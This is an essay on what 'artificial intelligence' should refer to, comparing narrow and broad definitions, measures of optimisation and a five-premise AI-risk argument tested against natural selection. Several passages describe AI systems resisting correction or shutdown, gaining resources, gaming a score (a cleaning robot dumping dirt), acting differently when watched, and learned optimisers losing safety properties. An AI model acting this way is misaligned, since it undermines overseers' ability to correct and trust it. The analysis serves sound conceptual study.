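# What "Artificial Intelligence" Should Refer To: Technical Systems, Optimising Processes and the Definition Problem in AI Risk

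## What the word "AI" has been used for, and what a definition has to do

Artificial intelligence, or AI, is the name of a research field that began in the 1950s and, more loosely, of the machines and programs that came out of it. Most people who write about the dangers of AI have such programs in mind. A smaller number use the word for anything that steadily pushes the world towards some outcomes over others, including corporations, markets and even natural selection. The choice between these usages determines what an argument about the risks of AI, or a law about AI, applies to.

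People can disagree about the sentence "AI already runs the world" because they use "AI" differently or because they believe different facts. A software engineer who takes "AI" to mean computer programs calls the sentence false, because people still make many important decisions. An economist who applies the term to large companies and financial markets calls it true, because these shape most people's lives and nobody fully steers them. If the two would give the same answers when asked about programs alone and then about companies alone, they disagree only about the word. Two engineers who both mean software disagree about a fact if one believes that programs now decide most loans and prices with little human review and the other does not. Often a dispute involves both kinds of disagreement. The economist may think that governments could bring big companies under control within a few years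 while the engineer doubts it, and neither notices because they are arguing over whether a company is AI.

### How the term began

The phrase "artificial intelligence" dates from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). The proposal, dated 31 August, was for ten men to spend two months studying the subject at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. John McCarthy taught mathematics there; Marvin Minsky was at Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester at IBM and Claude Shannon at Bell Telephone Laboratories. They started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described exactly enough for a machine to simulate it. Their seven topics included programming a computer to use language, nets of artificial neurons, self-improvement and creativity. The proposal is about machines throughout and does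 not define intelligence.

There was already a rival name, "cybernetics", which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician Norbert Wiener had coined in the 1940s for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. McCarthy (1988), in *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*, recalled that he invented the new term partly "to escape association" with Wiener's. He thought the cyberneticists were wrong to concentrate on analogue feedback, and he wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to argue with him. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the phrase a marketing term from its first use, which grouped unrelated problems together, appealed to a funder and kept Wiener at a distance. Both accounts say the name was meant to create distance from Wiener, but McCarthy's also includes a technical disagreement,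 so marketing is probably only part of the explanation.

The subject that McCarthy avoided was broad. *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950), a popular book revised in 1954, took up an idea from Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar. Dubarle had imagined a "machine à gouverner", a computer that would gather statistics on human behaviour and govern by them. Wiener judged such a machine far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He worried about the people who would use it, and about rulers who needed no machine because they already governed by mechanical technique. In a 1950s version of the claim that "AI already runs the world", he wrote that a sort of governing machine was already operating on both sides of the Cold War, in the form of a "machine-like group of men" who made policy with the help of game theory.

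A few pages later Wiener extended the point to organisations in general. He argued that people whom an organisation uses "as cogs and levers and rods" are parts of a machine, and that it matters little that they are alive. He warned against handing decisions either to machines of metal or to "machines of flesh and blood", his term for bureaus, vast laboratories, armies and corporations. His argument depends on how an organisation uses its people, so on his account a firm whose staff question their orders is less of a machine than one whose staff only carry them out.

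Wiener's methods have since come back. *On AI vs/as cybernetics* quotes the computer scientist Michael Jordan, who observed in 2018 that Wiener's agenda, closely tied to statistics, pattern recognition and control theory, had come to dominate the field under McCarthy's term "artificial intelligence". But most researchers who took up the mathematics did not take up Wiener's interest in bureaus and armies. Someone who calls a corporation an "AI" today is closer to Wiener's subject than to McCarthy's.

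### The textbook definition of an agent

The field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, builds its account of AI around agents. The chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting" on it through actuators, the parts that change something in the surroundings. A person senses with eyes and ears and acts with hands and voice. A robot has cameras and motors, while a program receives keystrokes and network packets and responds by writing files or displaying text. The definition does not require an agent to be a machine, and *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides by Russell, Norvig and Roli drawn from the book, lists humans, robots, software robots and thermostats as agents.

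The mathematical definition also doesn't depend on what an agent is made of. An agent function, written f: P* → A, assigns an action from the set A to every possible history of perceptions, where P* is the set of all finite sequences of perceptions. One can picture it as a table with histories in the left column and actions in the right. The textbook distinguishes this table from the agent program, the concrete system that works out the actions. Computer code can do that, and in principle so can a committee that takes in sales figures and complaints and decides on price changes and hirings.

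Russell and Norvig treat the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They remark that one could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They also place AI at one end of the range of things that engineers design, where the artefacts have large computing resources and the decisions are hard. They therefore have a broad concept of an agent but a fairly narrow concept of AI. A writer who cites their concept of an agent to support a broad use of "AI" has to show that calling a market an agent, for example, helps predict something that a description of its traders would miss. In discussions of risk, an agent usually also has to choose its actions in pursuit of a goal.

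### Three positions

The narrow definition limits "AI" to technical systems, meaning machines or software that people build and run, and excludes organisations of people. McCarthy (2007) similarly described AI as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, especially intelligent computer programs". This definition is practical because engineers can test a technical system, copy it, alter its code or switch it off, and legislators can write rules for whoever sells it. Its weakness is the word "intelligent". In an exchange reproduced in a Conversation article on regulation, McCarthy admitted that nobody could yet say in general "what kinds of computational procedures we want to call intelligent".

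The broad definition covers any sufficiently powerful optimising process, meaning anything that reliably pushes the world towards a small set of outcomes, whether or not it has a mind, a plan or a designer. Its defenders point out that some well-known definitions of intelligence are based on achieving goals and do not mention circuits. If the danger lies in the pursuit of goals, they argue, it should not matter much what the thing pursuing them is made of. The word "artificial" is harder for them to account for. The article in The Conversation proposes that regulators read it as "not occurring in nature or not occurring in the same form in nature". A corporation fits that reading because people draw up its charter, but natural selection does not, so calling natural selection AI means ignoring the word "artificial".

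Bender accepts neither definition because, in her view, the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play Go, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of faces and generate text. Using one name for all of these suggests a single flexible learner, but Bender sees separate systems, each built for its own purpose. General definitions rely on human intelligence, which she also considers ill-defined. She offers no definition of her own, but warns that discussing AI without a working definition for the purpose at hand can lead to incoherence.

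One part of this is out of date. A protein-folding program and a face matcher are still different tools, but the leading general-purpose models of 2026 can each translate, write software, interpret images and solve mathematical problems, so the impression of one flexible technology is accurate for them. The advice about working definitions still holds, and it applies more strongly to the broad definition than to the narrow one, because the members of a class have less in common when it includes a government ministry and the evolution of the eye as well as chess and translation programs.

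### Reporting, stipulating, improving

People who argue about these positions often mean different things by "definition". A dictionary editor describes how people use a word, and a survey of newspapers would show if the description was wrong. By this standard the narrow definition is almost certainly more accurate, since few readers who see "AI" in a headline expect a story about a supermarket chain.

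A stipulation, by contrast, cannot be false. A company's safety team may stipulate that "large model" in its documents means any model with more than a hundred billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. That definition can still be useless, or mislead readers who revert to the ordinary meaning of "large".

Philosophers have also tried to improve concepts. One way, which Rudolf Carnap called explication, is to replace a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that stays reasonably close to the old usage, is as simple as possible and lets people state more general laws. In Carnap's example, everyday speech once counted whales as fish because they live in the sea, and zoologists adopted a narrower concept of fish that excludes whales and supports far more generalisations. In Sally Haslanger's ameliorative analysis, one first asks what a concept is for and then picks the meaning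 that serves that purpose, even where it departs from what speakers have in mind. Haslanger wanted to understand and fight injustice between the sexes, so she defined "woman" partly by a subordinate social position, knowing that most people do not take the word to mean this.

On this view, a broad definition of AI is not wrong just because it sounds odd. Its supporters can reply that they want a concept that covers every process that might lead to outcomes humanity does not want. We then have to ask whether grouping these processes together helps with that task.

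Definitions written for a purpose also reflect values. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. They find the same mixture in definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that rivals human intelligence in all areas. OpenAI defines AGI by whether systems outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which treats other kinds of work as less important. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed testing whether a machine can walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee, which gives weight to physical skill.

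Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also caution against using definitions to settle open factual questions, and this caution applies to arguments about risk. If we define AI as software that does what people want, then no AI can be misaligned, meaning that it pursues outcomes other than those the affected people want. If we define AI as any process that seeks power, then the claim that AI will seek power, one of the most disputed steps in the argument for AI risk, becomes true by definition, although neither definition changes how any system behaves.

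### Telling a dispute about words from a dispute about things

The philosopher David Chalmers has a test that the engineer and the economist could use to find out what kind of disagreement they have. In *Verbal Disputes*, he calls a dispute verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of a term and their apparent disagreement about the world arises wholly from that. His first example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and the dispute is over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west in turn, but not if it means passing in front of the squirrel, beside it and behind it.

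The test for whether a dispute is only about a word is to ban the word. If the parties can still state a disagreement that was part of the original one, the dispute was about more than the word. People who argue over whether Pluto is a planet have little left to argue about without the word "planet", but people who argue over whether O.J. Simpson is a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he killed his former wife.

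For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers adds the "subscript gambit", which gives each meaning of X its own label. AI₁ could stand for technical systems and AI₂ for powerful optimising processes of any kind. The engineer and the economist may then agree that AI₁ does not run the world and that AI₂, in the form of companies and markets, does a good deal to run it. If they have nothing else to disagree about, their dispute was purely verbal. But they may still disagree about whether a company would resist correction as a program might, or whether the same remedies would work on both. In that case their dispute was only partly verbal, and they can drop that part and discuss the rest.

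Miranda Vilchis usefully distinguishes disputes about terms, concepts and things. People might dispute a term, such as whether to print "AI" on the cover of a book about corporations. They might dispute whether corporations and programs belong under one concept, which depends on what the concept is for. Or they might dispute whether a corporation can hold off its regulators for ten years, which no choice of vocabulary will settle.

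The choice of word can matter even after the test has been applied. Chalmers gives the example of law, where somebody has to decide what "marriage" covers, and of charged terms such as "torture", where applying the word changes people's attitude to the act. Both examples now fit "AI", since statutes use the word and it alarms some people and appeals to others. The book chapter *Chalmers’s Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* raises the further objection that the method assumes speakers control what their words mean. Even if an author introduces AI₂ carefully at the start, most readers, and perhaps the author, will soon go back to picturing software.

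### What a wide category costs

That kind of drift can take the place of an argument. *The central fallacy the second worst argument in the world* recounts that in 2012 the blogger Scott Alexander described what he considered the worst argument in the world, which he named the noncentral fallacy. Someone places a thing in a category as an atypical member, then treats it as if it had the typical member's features. His example is an opponent of a statue to Martin Luther King Jr. who objects that King was a criminal. King did break a law against peaceful protest, but people dislike criminals for their greed and the harm they do to the innocent, and King's offence involved neither.

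A broad definition of AI invites the non-central fallacy in two directions. Someone can argue that corporations are dangerous because they are AI and AI could wipe out humanity, which applies to companies a danger that people worked out with software in mind. Someone can also argue that AI is safe because corporations are AI and we have lived with them for centuries, which treats the record of companies as evidence about software. *Defending the non central fallacy* points out that naming the fallacy is not enough to refute such an argument, and that the critic has to show the argument no longer convinces once it is laid out in that form. For AI, that means finding the feature on which the conclusion depends and checking whether the atypical case has it.

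Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in the 2007 essay "The Virtue of Narrowness" that one can say more about a single apple than about all the apples in the world, because what is true of one may be false of another. Similarly, if every AI₁ that matters is also an AI₂, then whatever is true of all AI₂ is true of those AI₁, but the reverse does not follow. Adding members to a class can shorten the list of things that are true of all of them, but never lengthen it. For example, an engineer can copy a program in minutes but nobody can copy natural selection, so if natural selection counts as AI, it is no longer true that all AI can be copied quickly.

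Breadth is sometimes worth its drawbacks. Newton's law of gravitation is better for covering both apples and moons, because they share the one property it depends on, their mass. Optimising processes might also share some property that makes them dangerous in the same way, but we would have to discover that by studying them, and giving them all the same label doesn't establish it.

### The argument for AI risk in five premises

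The claim that advanced AI could take control away from humanity for good, or destroy it, has many versions. A common one rests on five premises about some system:

1. The system outperforms those who would oppose it in many domains.
2. It pursues certain outcomes consistently, adapting its means as circumstances change.
3. Those outcomes differ from what people want.
4. Pursuing them gives it reason to gain resources and resist correction.
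5. People, rivals and law cannot stop it in time.

The same three questions apply to each of the seven cases that follow, from natural selection to the word "superintelligence" in US orders and bills: which definitions include it, which of these premises hold for it, and what remedy follows.

The premises are more demanding than they look. A chess program that beats every champion does not satisfy the first, because it is superior only at chess. The second requires flexibility as well as persistence, and the sphex wasp described in *Intelligent Agents* has only one way of reaching its outcome. It drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes inside to check that all is well, and then drags the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp goes back to the dragging step, and it will do so dozens of times without changing its plan.

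The third premise does not require malice. The same chapter describes a cleaning robot that is scored on how much dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift, and that can maximise its score by repeatedly cleaning the floor and dumping the dirt back on it. Wiener used old stories to make the point. He argued that a decision-making machine that cannot learn will be as literal as the monkey's paw, which grants a father's wish for a hundred pounds by having the money paid as consolation for his son's death. He compared a machine that can learn to the genie in the bottle, since nothing obliges it to decide as people would have decided.

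The fourth premise follows from the earlier ones only with some extra reasoning. A system is more likely to bring about almost any outcome if it still exists and has more money, energy or influence. If the system can foresee this, it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, even though nobody gave it a fear of death. A process that foresees nothing cannot have such a reason, so we have to ask whether something else would make it resist shutdown. Perhaps the variants that happen to resist correction are the ones that last.

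The fifth premise is as much about the system's surroundings as about the system itself, and the words "in time" matter a good deal. An eight-year court case may be quick enough to stop a slow process but not a fast one. Strong rivals can also make up for weak laws, provided they want the system stopped.

Something can fail to satisfy several of these premises and still do great harm. Wiener denied that the governing machine could control anybody by itself, and feared it because one group of people could use it to control the rest. That is a danger of misuse, and the remedy is to restrain the group. The premises also support a conclusion together only if the same thing satisfies all of them. If someone showed that corporations outperform their opponents, that a computer program has reason to resist correction, and that nobody can halt natural selection, no conclusion about "AI" would follow,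 because no single system would have met more than one of the conditions.

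## Natural selection, and the definition of intelligence as optimisation

Natural selection is less like a computer program than anything else the broad definition of AI covers. Nobody built it, and it has no parts that an engineer could remove and examine. When inherited differences affect how many offspring organisms leave, the variants that leave more become more common, and over many generations this has produced eyes, wings and brains. Natural selection was also one of the examples from which the broad definition developed. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for narrow concepts in 2007 but proposed a very broad one in a series of blog posts in 2008.

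### How three examples became one concept

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a post from September 2008, Yudkowsky recalls writing some years earlier about how evolution produced human intelligence. He saw the two as opposites, because natural selection has no foresight and tries everything out in reality, whereas a person can imagine a plan, see that it fails and drop it before acting. Then he started a science-fiction story about a device that was neither a mind nor a form of evolution. It was a physical effect that reached back through time. A certain outcome had to happen, so the event that led to it had to happen, and so did the event before that. This third example made him look for what all three had in common. Each squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible, and he called anything that does this an "optimization process".

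*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* calls the device the Outcome Pump and treats it as a kind of genie. Suppose a man asks it to get his elderly mother out of a burning building. An explosion that throws her out would satisfy the request. A human rescuer would never consider the explosion, so the man does not think to rule it out. The Outcome Pump is as literal as Wiener's monkey's paw, but without any magic or malice, because it contains nothing that could understand the request.

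Yudkowsky thought that the wider concept cleared up a confusion. People who define intelligence as achieving goals tend to picture something that wants things. They then wonder whether it might reconsider its goals, or notice that its programmers meant something else. Nobody wonders this about an Outcome Pump. But he did not conclude that the three examples were otherwise alike, and he complained about people who call both natural selection and human design "evolutionary", since he thought the two almost entirely different in several important respects.

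Some writers came to prefer the phrase "really powerful optimization process" to "AI" or "superintelligence". In *Really Powerful Optimization Process*, a short reference entry on the Alignment Forum, Davis, Grognor and greenrd explain that "artificial intelligence" can suggest something like a person, while a machine with no feelings or other human qualities could still change the future drastically. Yudkowsky went further in *Optimization* (September 2008), calling the notion of a powerful optimisation process necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. He argued that if a program hacks its way across the internet and kills everyone, it is no help to the victims that the program was "not really intelligent". This is a good argument that the danger does not depend on human-like thought, but it does not show that optimisation is all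 we need to discuss, because the argument for AI risk also has premises about self-protection and outside checks.

### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how strongly a process optimises, which he set out most fully in *Measuring Optimization Power*, a post of October 2008. It needs a ranking of outcomes, from those the process favours least to those it favours most, and a way to count the possible outcomes. One then finds the share of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the outcome that actually occurred:

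optimisation power in bits = −log₂ (outcomes ranked at least as high as the actual one ÷ all possible outcomes)

If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the process brings about the best of them, the share of outcomes at least as good is 1/1,024. Since 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10, the process has exerted 10 bits of optimisation. The second-best outcome would give 2/1,024, or 9 bits. Each extra bit halves the share, so 20 bits corresponds to about one in a million.

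The same event can have very different scores, depending on how outcomes are ranked and which ones count as possible. In an invented example from biology, each of ten positions in a bacterial gene can hold one of two DNA letters, which allows 1,024 versions of the gene. After months of antibiotic treatment, every surviving bacterium carries the version that grows best in the presence of the drug, which gives a score of 10 bits. If we instead rank the versions by how well they grow without the drug, the same version might come 512th, because defences against the drug slow growth when it is absent. Half of all versions would then rank at or above it, and the score would be 1 bit. If we return to the first ranking but allow any of the four DNA letters at each position, there are 1,048,576 possible versions. The survivors still carry the best one, so the score is 20 bits.

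One can also ask what would have happened without the process. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post that compares several measures of optimisation, assumes a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if an agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The default for a chess program might be a player who moves at random, but a default for natural selection is harder to choose. Any living thing looks almost infinitely improbable compared with a random arrangement of atoms, but much less so compared with a population that mutates without selection. Yudkowsky accepted that nobody can calculate exact figures outside small, formal problems, and offered his measure as an ideal to approximate.

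The ranking is the more serious difficulty, because nobody can look up what natural selection "prefers". A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that with enough freedom to choose the preferences, we could explain any behaviour as optimisation. Yudkowsky replied that the preferences have to help us predict something in advance. Talk of aims is useful if stating what a system aims at, and how strong it is, shortens the full description of what it does. It doesn't help with a coin that always lands heads, because "it always lands heads" is shorter than any description that gives the coin a goal. Natural selection passes this test fairly well. A doctor who knows only that bacteria which survive an antibiotic leave more descendants can predict resistance on a ward that uses a lot of it, without knowing which mutation will cause it.

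Sometimes no ranking exists because, as Yudkowsky noted, one gene variant can displace a second, the second a third, and the third the first. Strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* can do this. A strain that makes a poison kills a sensitive strain, a resistant strain that makes no poison outgrows the poisonous one, and the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one because resistance slows growth. Yudkowsky said that we cannot describe a population as optimising while it is in such a cycle.

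A high score is not always evidence of an optimiser either. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* described a setting in which any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of only 10 bits would be evidence against an optimiser there, even though chance alone would produce a result that good just once in 1,024 tries.

The measure also leaves out the resources used to reach an outcome and what depends on that outcome. Yudkowsky accounted for resources by defining intelligence as *efficient* optimisation, power divided by the resources used, which let him call evolution stupid by human standards even though no engineer could build a butterfly. But even when divided by resources, the number of bits cannot measure how dangerous a process is, because it does not reflect what is at stake. Sorting a shuffled pack of 52 cards into one chosen order picks out one arrangement from about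 8 × 10⁶⁷, or roughly 226 bits. In one of Yudkowsky's own examples, a single switch decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, and setting it correctly takes one bit.

### Definitions that exclude more

Other writers have tried to define "intelligent", "optimiser" and "agent" more precisely. Natural selection, a thermostat, a bottle cap and a chess program are useful test cases for these definitions, because most people are confident that the bottle cap should not qualify and fairly confident that the chess program should.

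Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter started from the definitions that others had offered, of which they collected more than 70, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They made this exact with a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) describes the formula as the sum of how well the agent performs everywhere, with simpler environments counting more.

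A chess program scores badly on this measure because it wins in one environment, whose rules take a fairly long program to write down, and fails in nearly all the others. A thermostat is among the simplest reactive agents, which *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) places at the bottom of the scale, with a theoretically perfect agent at the top. A bottle cap would score the same as an agent that never acts, which is above zero only because some environments give rewards even to an agent that does nothing. Natural selection has no obvious score, because someone would first have to define its observations, actions and rewards, and the formula doesn't specify how to do that.

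Legg and Hutter's measure has the same kind of weakness as Yudkowsky's. The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, and Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless the choice of computer is restricted. On a machine with chess built in, the rules of chess would be a very short program, and a chess champion would look far more intelligent. The measure is also purely theoretical, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. Yudkowsky's measure divides by the resources used, whereas Legg and Hutter considered resource limits superfluous or wrong in a definition of intelligence. Their definition could therefore count an agent that needed a million years as highly intelligent, even though people would have plenty of time to stop it.

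Daniel Filan's 2018 post *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* used an example from Abram Demski to criticise the idea that a system optimises for something if there is much more of it than there would be without the system. By that standard, a bottle cap optimises for keeping water in the bottle, because far more water stays in with the cap on. Filan objected that the cap is only a rigid object, designed by someone who was optimising. He admitted that Yudkowsky's version of the idea avoids this problem, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description of the cap than "an optimiser", so he added a harder example. His liver is complicated, and he would earn nothing without it, but it is not optimising his bank balance.

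In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan showed that the same idea also fails in the other direction. The name comes from a thought experiment in which someone freely chooses an act that a hidden mechanism would have forced anyway. Suppose a second chess program would take over if the first one stopped. The first program then doesn't make winning more likely, but it is clearly optimising for a win. For the same reason, removing an optimiser does little as a remedy if another would do the same thing in its place.

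Filan wanted a definition that refers to a system's internal workings, so that someone could tell from a program's code, before running it, whether it optimises. He did not have one, and when he later reviewed the post, he knew of none that met his standard. Evan Hubinger and colleagues came closest in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective that the system itself represents. The definition is explicitly about internal structure, not behaviour. A chess program that examines thousands of move sequences and scores the resulting positions is an optimiser. A thermostat is not, because it has a target temperature but follows one fixed rule instead of searching. Natural selection does involve trying out alternatives,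 but on a strict reading it doesn't qualify either, because nothing in a population stores a formula for fitness that could be used to score them.

This definition awkwardly excludes a neural network that might learn to choose excellent moves in a single step, without comparing alternatives, even though it would beat the same opponents as the searching program, which does count as an optimiser. The difference in structure may be useful to an engineer who wants to know how a system will behave in new situations, but it may not matter to someone who has to play against the system or live with what it does.

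In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint calls a physical system an optimising system if it moves towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. He applies this test to the whole system instead of looking for an optimiser inside it. His example from computing is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer. Similarly, a tree that loses a branch keeps growing towards its full size. Billiard balls do not return to any particular arrangement after someone nudges one, so a billiard table is not an optimising system.

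On Flint's account, a room with a heater and a thermostat counts as an optimising system, since the temperature recovers after someone opens a window. So does a chess program together with its board and opponent, because it reaches winning positions from many different starting points whatever the opponent plays. The bottle does not count, because its target states, those with the water inside, are no fewer than its starting states, and a drop that gets out does not go back. One reader objected that this verdict depends on where Flint drew the boundary of the basin. Flint can answer that an escaped drop stays outside wherever one draws it. His definition also includes a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley, but only as a weak case, because a small wall would stop it.

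Natural selection fits this definition best on a small scale. In a dish that contains an antibiotic, a large and varied population of bacteria will tend to become resistant, even if someone wipes away half of it. For life as a whole, the target is much less clear. A reader of Flint's essay proposed that it is any stable balance between species, and that of the many such balances, one could be a world without intelligent animals. If so, it would be a mistake to call intelligence the target of evolution.

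*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents instead of optimisers. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy, its way of choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is too cold, making the room colder. The thermostat is therefore not an agent, although its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. A finished chess program also won't adjust if someone changes the rules without updating it, but a program that keeps learning from its games would. Natural selection fits the definition surprisingly well. If a gene that used to help bacteria begins to harm them, the population will lose it over the generations, even though no individual bacterium changes its behaviour.

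Applied to the four test cases, the definitions give these results:

| Definition | Natural selection | Thermostat | Bottle cap | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Optimization Power* | Yes, unless it goes in circles | Borderline, since a simple rule describes it | No | Yes |
| *Universal Intelligence* | No clear score | Very low | That of an agent that does nothing | Low |
| Filan (looks at internal workings) | "Sort of" | Left open | No | Yes, if it searches |
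| *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* | No | No | No | Yes, if it searches |
| *The ground of optimization* | Yes, for a population in steady conditions | Yes, with its room and heater | No | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes, over generations | No | No | Only if it keeps learning |

Whether natural selection belongs with AI therefore depends on which of these definitions is used. It qualifies most easily under definitions based on results and how they respond to change, and least easily under those that require a search inside a mechanism. A writer who says that "any powerful optimising process" could be dangerous should say which definition they mean, because the claim would need different evidence under each.

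### Does the name assume the danger?

Some readers on LessWrong, the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's posts, objected that the term "really powerful optimization process" assumes what it is supposed to prove. One compared it to settling whether the Moon is made of Gouda by renaming it the "Giant Heavenly Gouda Ball". This critic said that the term "artificial intelligence" separates machines from people on technical grounds, since the two demonstrably solve problems in different ways. The new term is meant to separate human from non-human intelligence on moral grounds, which the critic thought was much less clearly justified.

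The defenders replied that naming a concept does not imply that any example of it exists. Someone can define "powerful optimisation process" and then ask whether anyone is likely to build one. They added that "artificial intelligence" is misleading too, because it makes people expect a human-like mind. One participant used "optimiser" because many things they had wanted to say about intelligences turned out, on reflection, to be true of optimisers in general.

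Another critic objected that picturing a powerful optimiser as something that forces the world into a shape it chose beforehand covers only the frightening case. The reply does not fully answer this more specific objection. A program that designs aircraft wings by testing millions of shapes in a simulator optimises very well, but only inside the simulator. An agent could also have a goal of disturbing the world as little as possible, and a more intelligent version of it would find better ways to leave things alone, so it would have less visible effect. The critic suggested calling the frightening case "scary AI" and admitting that scary AI is scary by definition.

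Both sides have a point, because the concept itself assumes nothing, but the word "powerful" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean that a process hits a very small target, as the person sorting cards does, or that it has a large effect on people's lives. Yudkowsky's measure captures only the first meaning, while the argument for AI risk depends on the second.

In 2025 a LessWrong contributor proposed "Outcome Influencing Systems" as a more neutral umbrella term. It covers any system that has preferences and uses its capabilities to push events towards what it prefers, including programs, people, teams, governments, markets and social movements. The definition refers to capabilities rather than intelligence. It divides capabilities into skill, access to resources and versatility, so an organisation with mediocre planning and a lot of money still counts as capable. It also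 separates a system's preferences from those of its members. For example, an employee may work hard for a company that is preparing to replace them with software.

The term makes it easier to discuss a company and a program together without implying that one is a kind of the other, but it is extremely broad. The contributor accepts that a bottle cap qualifies, as a system with very little versatility, and argues in *ball+gravity has a downhill preference* that a ball on a slope has preferences in the same technical sense as a person. If the term covers caps and balls, learning that something is an Outcome Influencing System tells us almost nothing about it. Another reader asked what such a general theory could add, since thermostats and most ordinary software are safe and the danger comes from a particular kind of powerful model. The contributor answered that classifying many systems, including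 well-understood ones, might produce results that also apply to the dangerous ones. This work had barely begun, the contributor conceded, and until it produces such results the term is a neutral label rather than a theory.

### Natural selection and the argument for AI risk

Natural selection fits the broad definition but not the narrow one. Antibiotic resistance is a good test of how many of the five premises natural selection satisfies, because people try hard to prevent resistance and often fail.

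An infection can contain billions of bacteria. Errors in copying DNA make a few of them different, and bacteria also pass genes to one another. If one of them happens to be able to break down an antibiotic or pump it out, the treatment kills its competitors and its descendants soon replace them. Chemists designed the antibiotic methicillin to withstand the enzyme with which staphylococci destroyed penicillin. Doctors began to use it in 1959, and British hospitals found resistant staphylococci within about two years. The bacteria could adapt this quickly without understanding anything because there were so many of them and they multiplied fast.

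Natural selection cannot prepare for the future, because it has no way to favour a variant for being useful later. Suppose one bacterium in a hundred million resists drug A, and one in a hundred million, independently, resists drug B. Among ten billion bacteria, about a hundred will resist A. If a doctor gives A alone, those hundred multiply to ten billion, of which about a hundred also resist B, so switching to B fails in the same way. But only one bacterium in 10¹⁶ resists both drugs from the start, so if the doctor gives them together, the chance that any of the original ten billion can survive is about one in a million. This is partly why doctors treat tuberculosis and HIV with several drugs at once. An opponent who could plan would defeat this method by building up resistance to B while facing only A.

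Two premises hold for natural selection, though the first needs a qualification about speed. Natural selection is capable in many domains, since it has produced flight, sonar and immune systems, but it usually takes many generations, and over a few years it outdoes people only where generations are short. Its outcomes also differ from what people want, and it can produce a lethal infection without malice.

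Natural selection fits the idea of goal pursuit only in part. It consistently favours variants that reproduce better, but which variants those are changes with the surroundings, and no plan connects one step to the next. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has argued that we can fully understand natural selection only if we treat "Mother Nature" as having beliefs and desires. von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, agrees that a purely physical description misses real patterns, but objects that the supposed beliefs are unnecessary. We can predict what selection will favour without supposing that it believes anything. This difference matters for the risk argument because a system with beliefs can be wrong about whether someone is watching it, or can act differently when it knows that someone is.

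Lineages of organisms protect themselves, but natural selection does not protect itself. Bacteria become resistant only to what has already been killing them. The strains that withstand treatment survive, so over time bacteria can seem to be defending themselves against doctors, but they do not hold back during a trial in order to spread once it is over. When people sterilise an instrument, selection has nothing left to act on, and nothing in the process keeps it going.

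The premise that outside checks fail is true of natural selection as a whole, which nobody can switch off, but false in many particular cases. The smallpox virus had infected people for many centuries, but a vaccination campaign eliminated it by 1977, before any variant arose that could evade the vaccine. Whether people can stop an organism depends on how quickly it varies, how large its population is and whether it can survive where they can't reach it.

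Natural selection therefore satisfies some of the premises fully and others only in a weaker form. It is strong evidence that a process can defeat human countermeasures without having a mind, but poor evidence about what a system with foresight would do, because the methods that work best against resistance rely on selection's lack of foresight. A process without foresight can also produce something that has it. Evolution produced human beings, who can plan ahead and who use contraception even though selection favours reproduction. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* raises the corresponding worry about training, that when one optimiser produces another, the safety properties of the first may not carry over to the second.

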